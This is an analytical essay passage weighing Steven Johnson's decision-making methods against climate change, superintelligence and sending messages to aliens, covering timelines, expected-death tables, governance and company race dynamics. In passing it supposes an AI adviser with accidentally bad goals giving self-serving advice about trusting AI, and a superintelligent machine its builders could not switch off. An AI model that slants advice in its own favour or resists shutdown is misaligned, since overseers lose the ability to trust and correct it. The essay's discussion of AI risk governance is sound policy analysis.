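Scientific American's *Interstellar Message Beamed to Nearby Exoplanet* reports that the group and its partners sent the message from a radio antenna in Tromsø, Norway, on 16, 17 and 18 October 2017, and announced it a month later. Their target was GJ 273b, a possibly habitable planet 12.36 light years away. The message will arrive in early 2030, and a prompt reply could reach Earth in the middle of 2042. Vakoch hoped that someone would remember to look for one in 25 years. If the recipients sent Brin's rocket instead, at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take about 124 years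 and arrive around 2154. Johnson was therefore wrong about how soon METI could have consequences, by a factor of at least 200 for a reply.

He may still be right that nothing will come of this message. Benford calculates that its effective power was only a hundredth of Arecibo's, too weak for telescopes like ours to read at that distance. A listener would also have to be watching the Sun's small patch of sky and then guess the data rate and coding method. But later senders could use stronger transmitters, and they would not have to wait thousands of years for an answer.

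### How well the three cases fit together

The time scales of the other two cases have also changed. In the 2015 essay, Johnson wrote that most AI researchers put superhuman AI at least 50 years away, and he found that delay perhaps the most encouraging thing in the debate. Some forecasters now expect it within a few years. Climate change is already doing serious damage. Harm to later generations is still a large part of all three cases, but people alive today could suffer from any of them.

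Climate change, AI and messages to the stars differ in how many people have to cooperate to avoid disaster. Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, writes that reversing climate change takes a concerted effort by all the world's peoples, while the danger from AI requires control over its development. No single emitter can ruin or save the climate alone. With messages to the stars, and perhaps with superintelligence, one reckless group could be enough to cause disaster. If 20 groups are able to go ahead and each independently has a 10 percent chance of deciding to, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, even though each group would most likely hold back.

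Johnson seems to have noticed this in the 2017 article. His examples of decisions that risk extinction are superintelligent computers and METI, but not climate change, and he warns that "the gamblers will always set the agenda" unless there is some global oversight. Comparing only those two makes more sense than comparing all three when the question is who should be allowed to act. But the evidence is much better for AI than for METI, because researchers can experiment on AI systems and nobody has ever observed an alien civilisation.

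| | Climate change | Superintelligence | METI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to consequences | Already under way, and will last for centuries | Uncertain: forecasts run from a few years to many decades | About 25 years for a reply from GJ 273b; 50,000 for one from M13 |
| Reversibility | Partial and slow, since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Developers can stop before they build it; afterwards, perhaps nobody could | Senders can stop, but nobody can recall a signal |
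| Strength of evidence | Strong: direct measurements and well-tested models | Mixed: experiments on current AI, but only arguments about extinction | Very weak: analogies with human history |
| How few could commit everyone | No small group could | Possibly one company or government | A few people with a powerful transmitter |
| Who now decides | Governments, companies and consumers, with UN treaties as a framework | A few AI companies and the governments that regulate them | Whoever controls a transmitter, with no binding international rule |

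## What Johnson proposes, and whether it suits decisions about AI

Johnson's proposals for global choices are mostly about how people should think, and he says much less about how they should reach a decision that binds everyone. In his 2015 essay in How We Get To Next, he writes that if superintelligence turns out to be an existential threat, the best defence will probably be people's own skill at "hypothesizing, predicting, simulating, thinking ahead".

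### Simulations, fiction and outsiders

In the 2018 interview, Johnson described an idea from *Mirror Worlds*, a book by the computer scientist David Gelernter. Software would collect data from everything in a city, and planners could use it to simulate what would happen if they closed a bridge. Climate scientists already run similar simulations of the whole planet.

Superintelligence is much harder to simulate than the climate. A climate model rests on known physics, and researchers can check it against past temperatures. Nobody has data on a superintelligent machine, and a program that could predict its choices in detail would have to be about as capable as the machine. Researchers can put today's AI models in simulated offices and computer networks and watch what they do. They probably learn something about the next model this way, but less about a far more capable one.

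When there is nothing to simulate, people can still tell stories. Kevin Kelly told Johnson for the 2015 essay that science fiction lets a society debate and rehearse the future, and that it was turning from entertainment into "infrastructure". Johnson repeated the idea in the interview and added that fiction probably contains more things that later happened than official predictions do. That may be true, but writers have published so many stories that some were bound to come true, and nobody could have picked those out beforehand. As with scenario planning, though, the stories don't have to come true to be useful.

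A more serious worry is that everyone rehearses the same story. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain that debates about AI grow out of 1990s science fiction. In that decade the novelist Vernor Vinge was urging people to prepare for the "Singularity", a moment when AI would go rapidly from human level to superintelligence. Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that this dream still shapes the debate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and takes the risks of AI seriously, makes a narrower complaint in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks some people who warned about those risks in 2023 and 2024 invited a backlash by using language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction".

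An idea that comes from a novel can still be right, so its origin is a weak objection. But people who have watched many films about robot uprisings may overlook dangers that look different. Johnson's habit of writing a better, a worse and a weird story is a reasonable precaution against this, as long as the weird story is less familiar than a robot uprising.

Outsiders can help with this too, because people who work at AI companies tend to have similar training, and many own shares in their employer. Johnson's High Line story suggests that outsiders can do more than criticise, since the artist, the photographer and the writer added an option that the officials had missed. An argument over whether to build superintelligence or ban it resembles the argument over who should pay to tear down the railway, because both leave out other options. For AI, these include building only specialised systems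 for medicine or science, or allowing each increase in ability only after developers pass agreed safety tests.

### AI as an adviser

Johnson wants machines in the group as well. In his example from the interview, a judge plans to release someone on low bail, and a program that has compared similar cases recommends against release. The judge doesn't have to follow the recommendation, but has a reason to look again. Johnson said there was some evidence that machine learning could make these decisions better than judges do. He may have had in mind *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017) by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They simulated an algorithm's decisions on past cases from New York City, without testing it in a courtroom, and estimated that it could reduce crimes by defendants awaiting trial by up to a quarter without jailing more people.

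The bail program is useful because it has learned from many defendants whose later behaviour is on record. No such record exists for superintelligence, so an AI adviser would have to rely on arguments, much as people do. It would also come from one of the companies whose plans it was judging. If its developers had accidentally given it bad goals, its advice on whether to trust AI would deserve the most doubt. Asking several models would help only partly, because companies train them on much of the same text and they may share the same mistakes.

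Johnson's project at Google, NotebookLM (now Gemini Notebook), is a more modest adviser that answers questions from documents the user selects. Johnson (2026), in *Introducing Expert Intelligence*, says the team wanted "a *guide* to the human-authored knowledge" that the user had gathered, "not an oracle". Each answer has citations that lead back to the original passage. He also describes an early hope that users could assemble a "brain trust" of experts from published books to debate a hard problem, similar to the varied group he recommends in *Farsighted*.

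Citations let people check whether an adviser has reported its sources correctly, which would be valuable to a government with more technical reports about AI than it can read. They don't help people much in checking the adviser's judgment about something no source has observed.

### How reviewers judged the advice

Critics disagreed about the global chapter. Publishers Weekly found Johnson "particularly interesting" on collective decisions. David Shaywitz in The Wall Street Journal thought the book lost momentum when it turned to global decisions, and preferred the final chapter on personal choices. James Crabtree in the Financial Times praised the examples and the positive approach.

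Adam Grant, in The New York Times, thought Johnson was at his best on impossibly complex decisions, including those about AI and sending signals to other stars. Johnson's analysis persuaded Grant that humanity should answer a call from aliens but not make one. Yet when Grant asked himself whether he felt better equipped to make long-term decisions, he wrote "I'm not sure". He fell back on the psychologist Ellen Langer's advice to "make the decision right", which means making the best of whatever one has chosen. That is sensible advice about a job or a house, but it would be little use to people who had built a superintelligent machine they could not switch off.

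Boston Review's critic was harsher, pointing out that Johnson admires controlled trials but offers no evidence that people who draw up weighted charts, or take longer over a choice, decide better or end up happier. The lack of evidence is a bigger problem for AI, since nobody can repeat the decision and count the successes. The main argument for Johnson's techniques is then that they take little time. A premortem takes a company an afternoon, and would be worth doing even if it only occasionally turned up a danger the company had missed.

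### Who decides, and by what rule

None of these techniques settles who has the authority to decide, what majority they need, or what happens to those who refuse to comply. The Boston Review critic noticed a smaller version of the same gap, which is that Johnson doesn't consider that a varied group may be good at producing options but bad at agreeing on one.

In the interview, Johnson recalled reading an article by the biographer Walter Isaacson that called the internet broken, and writing to ask him which body could decide on the repairs. Isaacson replied that it would be impossible in such a polarised age, which Johnson found "incredibly depressing". He later looked at blockchain projects, whose designers write the rules for collective decisions into the software. Those rules bind only people who choose to use the software, so they would not bind a company training a dangerous model on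 its own computers. In his 2017 article on METI, Johnson called for some global oversight of decisions that risk extinction, but left its form open.

AI developers have suggested more definite arrangements. According to The New Atlantis, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2016 that the company was looking for a way to let much of the world elect representatives to a governance board. He later imagined governments and trusted international institutions writing a document on what AI systems should and should never do, which developers would follow. Altman says who would write the rules, but he relies on developers to accept them, so his proposal is weakest where a developer has the most to gain by refusing.

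Johnson returned to the subject five years after the book in *How To Decide* (Johnson, 2023), the last part of a series on immortality. There he discusses "the hard problem of steering science and technology collectively". He opens with 26 September 2009, a slow news day on which, he writes, something momentous happened almost unnoticed. He may mean World Wide Views on Global Warming, held that day, in which about 4,000 ordinary citizens in 38 countries debated climate policy. A similar assembly would be one way to bring outsiders into decisions about AI, though governments would still have to act on its recommendations.

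It may also be better to leave some solutions open. Stewart Brand, a founder of Long Now, told Johnson for the 2015 essay that "defining potential, long-term problems is a great public service" but that "over-defining solutions early on is not". He said some problems go away and others have solutions that nobody can imagine at the start. Johnson's own essay supports Brand's point, because in it Johnson expected evolutionary software to produce the first superintelligent machine. A law written in 2015 on that assumption would have restricted the wrong technology and ignored language models.

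Kelly said in the same exchange that he knew of no law that had banned an invention before it appeared. Some laws have, such as Britain's 2001 ban on human reproductive cloning, passed when nobody had cloned a human. But legislators knew exactly which act they wanted to forbid, and few people wanted to do it. Superintelligence is much harder to define in a law, and many companies want to build it.

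Brand's caution applies more to detailed technical rules than to institutions. A government can require companies to report large training runs, or pay inspectors to test new models, without deciding in advance which safety technique is right. These measures would keep later choices open, which Johnson also favours.

### How much time is left

In the 2015 essay, Johnson took his figure of at least 50 years until superhuman AI from a survey by Bostrom, evidently the one Vincent Müller and Bostrom describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013, 170 people replied to that survey. The median respondent gave a 50 percent chance that by 2040 machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent also gave a 75 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years.

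Multiplying the two gives a 37.5 percent chance of superintelligence by 2070. The answers imply a higher figure, because the first step could also come after 2040 and the second could follow quickly. This estimate is rough, since medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly. So 50 years was somewhere near the middle of what the respondents expected, but Johnson's "at least" made it sound like a minimum.

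Forecasts in 2026 differ widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked about AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) in 2047.

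People can plan sensibly without choosing between these forecasts. If there is a real chance that the short one is right, anything that takes twenty years is a poor plan to rely on, and starting early does limited harm if the long one is right.

Much of Johnson's method would fit into the shorter period. The bin Laden planners had nine months, and their red team began work only days before the raid. An AI company could hold a premortem in an afternoon and write twelve scenarios in a week. It could also bring in outsiders before each major release.

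Other parts would come too late. Boston Review reports that Johnson wants schools to teach decision-making, but the pupils would still be at school when the AI Futures Project's date arrived. Governments took thirteen years to get from the first warning about the ozone layer to an agreement. Johnson says people almost always benefit from "time and a fresh perspective". People can still get a fresh perspective on a short horizon, but to get more time they would have to slow AI development, so a slowdown belongs on the full-spectrum map as a separate option. They could also reverse it if the danger turned out to be small.

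Johnson himself has become more concerned about how much time people have. In October 2024 he gave a speech accepting an award from the University of Pennsylvania's Positive Psychology Center, which Roughly Daily's *We are saved by making the future present to ourselves* quotes at length. He still recommended science fiction, scenario planning and simulation, but he said AI was making the future harder to predict and leaving people less time to learn and adapt. Human life expectancy doubled over about two hundred years, and societies are still dealing with the side effects. He asked what would happen if a change of that size took ten years, and said he didn't know.

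In Freethink's *Google AI exec*, a May 2025 conversation, Johnson mentioned alignment and safety among AI's unsolved problems. When asked, he said it was imaginable that software might one day write a Steven Johnson book with one click. He said a machine that could do it in ten minutes would be close to superintelligence, and "all of society will have to be restructured" around it. He was more worried about everyone else than about authors. His concern here was social upheaval, whereas in 2015 he had written about extinction.

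### A table with an unknown number

The bad events table needs a probability for each disaster, but people can only guess at one for superintelligence. The essayist Tom Johnson (2026), in *Well, That Sounds Bad*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. The computer scientist Cal Newport dismisses the prospect of superintelligence altogether in *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*.

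Suppose a government is deciding whether to delay superintelligence. For illustration, assume a delay would cause 5 million deaths by slowing medical progress, but would completely remove the risk of extinction. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people. A sceptic might guess that the risk of extinction without a delay is 0.001 percent.

| Guessed chance of extinction | Expected deaths if work goes ahead | Expected deaths from delay | Choice with fewer expected deaths |
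|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 5 million | Delay |
| 0.001% | 80,000 | 5 million | Go ahead |

The same method gives opposite answers, and the two guesses differ by a factor of 10,000. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, asks what data lie behind such forecasts, who profits if people believe them, and whether the figure is "a number pulled out of thin air". These are good questions, and they apply equally to forecasts that put the risk near zero. Véliz also calls humanity's record of predicting disruptive events abysmal. That is a reason to distrust confident estimates, high or low, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

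The table can still be useful for working out how high the probability must be to justify delay. In this example the two choices come out equal when 8 billion times the probability is 5 million, which happens at 0.0625 percent, or one chance in 1,600. The government then only has to judge whether the risk is above or below that figure. Delay would still come out ahead if Hubinger's guess were a hundred times too high.

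But the break-even probability depends on the other assumptions. If delay removed only a tenth of the risk, it would rise to 0.625 percent. If the government also counted future generations, and they came to a hundred times the number of people now alive, the original break-even probability would fall to 0.000625 percent. Even if the sceptics' guess were right, delay would then be the better choice. Since Johnson's subject is harm to later generations, he would have to say how much they count before anyone could use his table.

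Filling in more than one row also helps. Newport doesn't expect superintelligence, but he wants outside intervention because he thinks AI companies are running reckless experiments trying to build it. He and Hubinger might therefore agree on stricter safety rules for experiments, even though they would never agree on the probability of extinction.

### A method for one group, used by rivals

In Johnson's main example, President Obama made the final decision after officials debated the Abbottabad raid, and he had no competitors trying to carry it out first. By contrast, several companies in more than one country are trying to build superintelligence, and each can reason carefully and still continue because its competitors do.

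Some of the people building AI have understood the danger for years. A guest on Mounk's podcast, who had written about the field's leaders, said that Elon Musk had been saying since 2012 that AI terrified him, yet built the Grok models anyway. In a statement that Tom Johnson quotes, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, described its staff as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" while believing it could kill everyone. Public pressure has not stopped them either. More than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause, but most people's attention then moved on, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

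A better premortem might not help when the risk also depends on what a rival does. Suppose two companies both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent if either rushes and 2 percent if both wait. A company that waits alone loses its customers, and the risk stays at 10 percent because its rival is still rushing. Companies that care enough about reducing the risk by 8 points would both wait if each were sure the other would, but neither can get that assurance from its own deliberations.

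The best reply for Johnson is that the group can include rivals. He advises bringing in different kinds of people and drawing out what only one member knows. This would suit a meeting of AI companies and governments quite well, since each company knows about failures in its own models that the others haven't seen. Working through the same scenarios might also show them that they all prefer a joint delay. And they could use the method to choose rules for everyone instead of deciding separately whether to build.

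This is a good answer for companies that roughly agree about the risk. A company that puts the risk at a thousandth of a percent would see little reason to wait, whatever its rivals did. Even companies that agreed about the risk would need a way to catch cheating. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Negotiators on AI would face a similar difficulty. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell what a company is training inside it.
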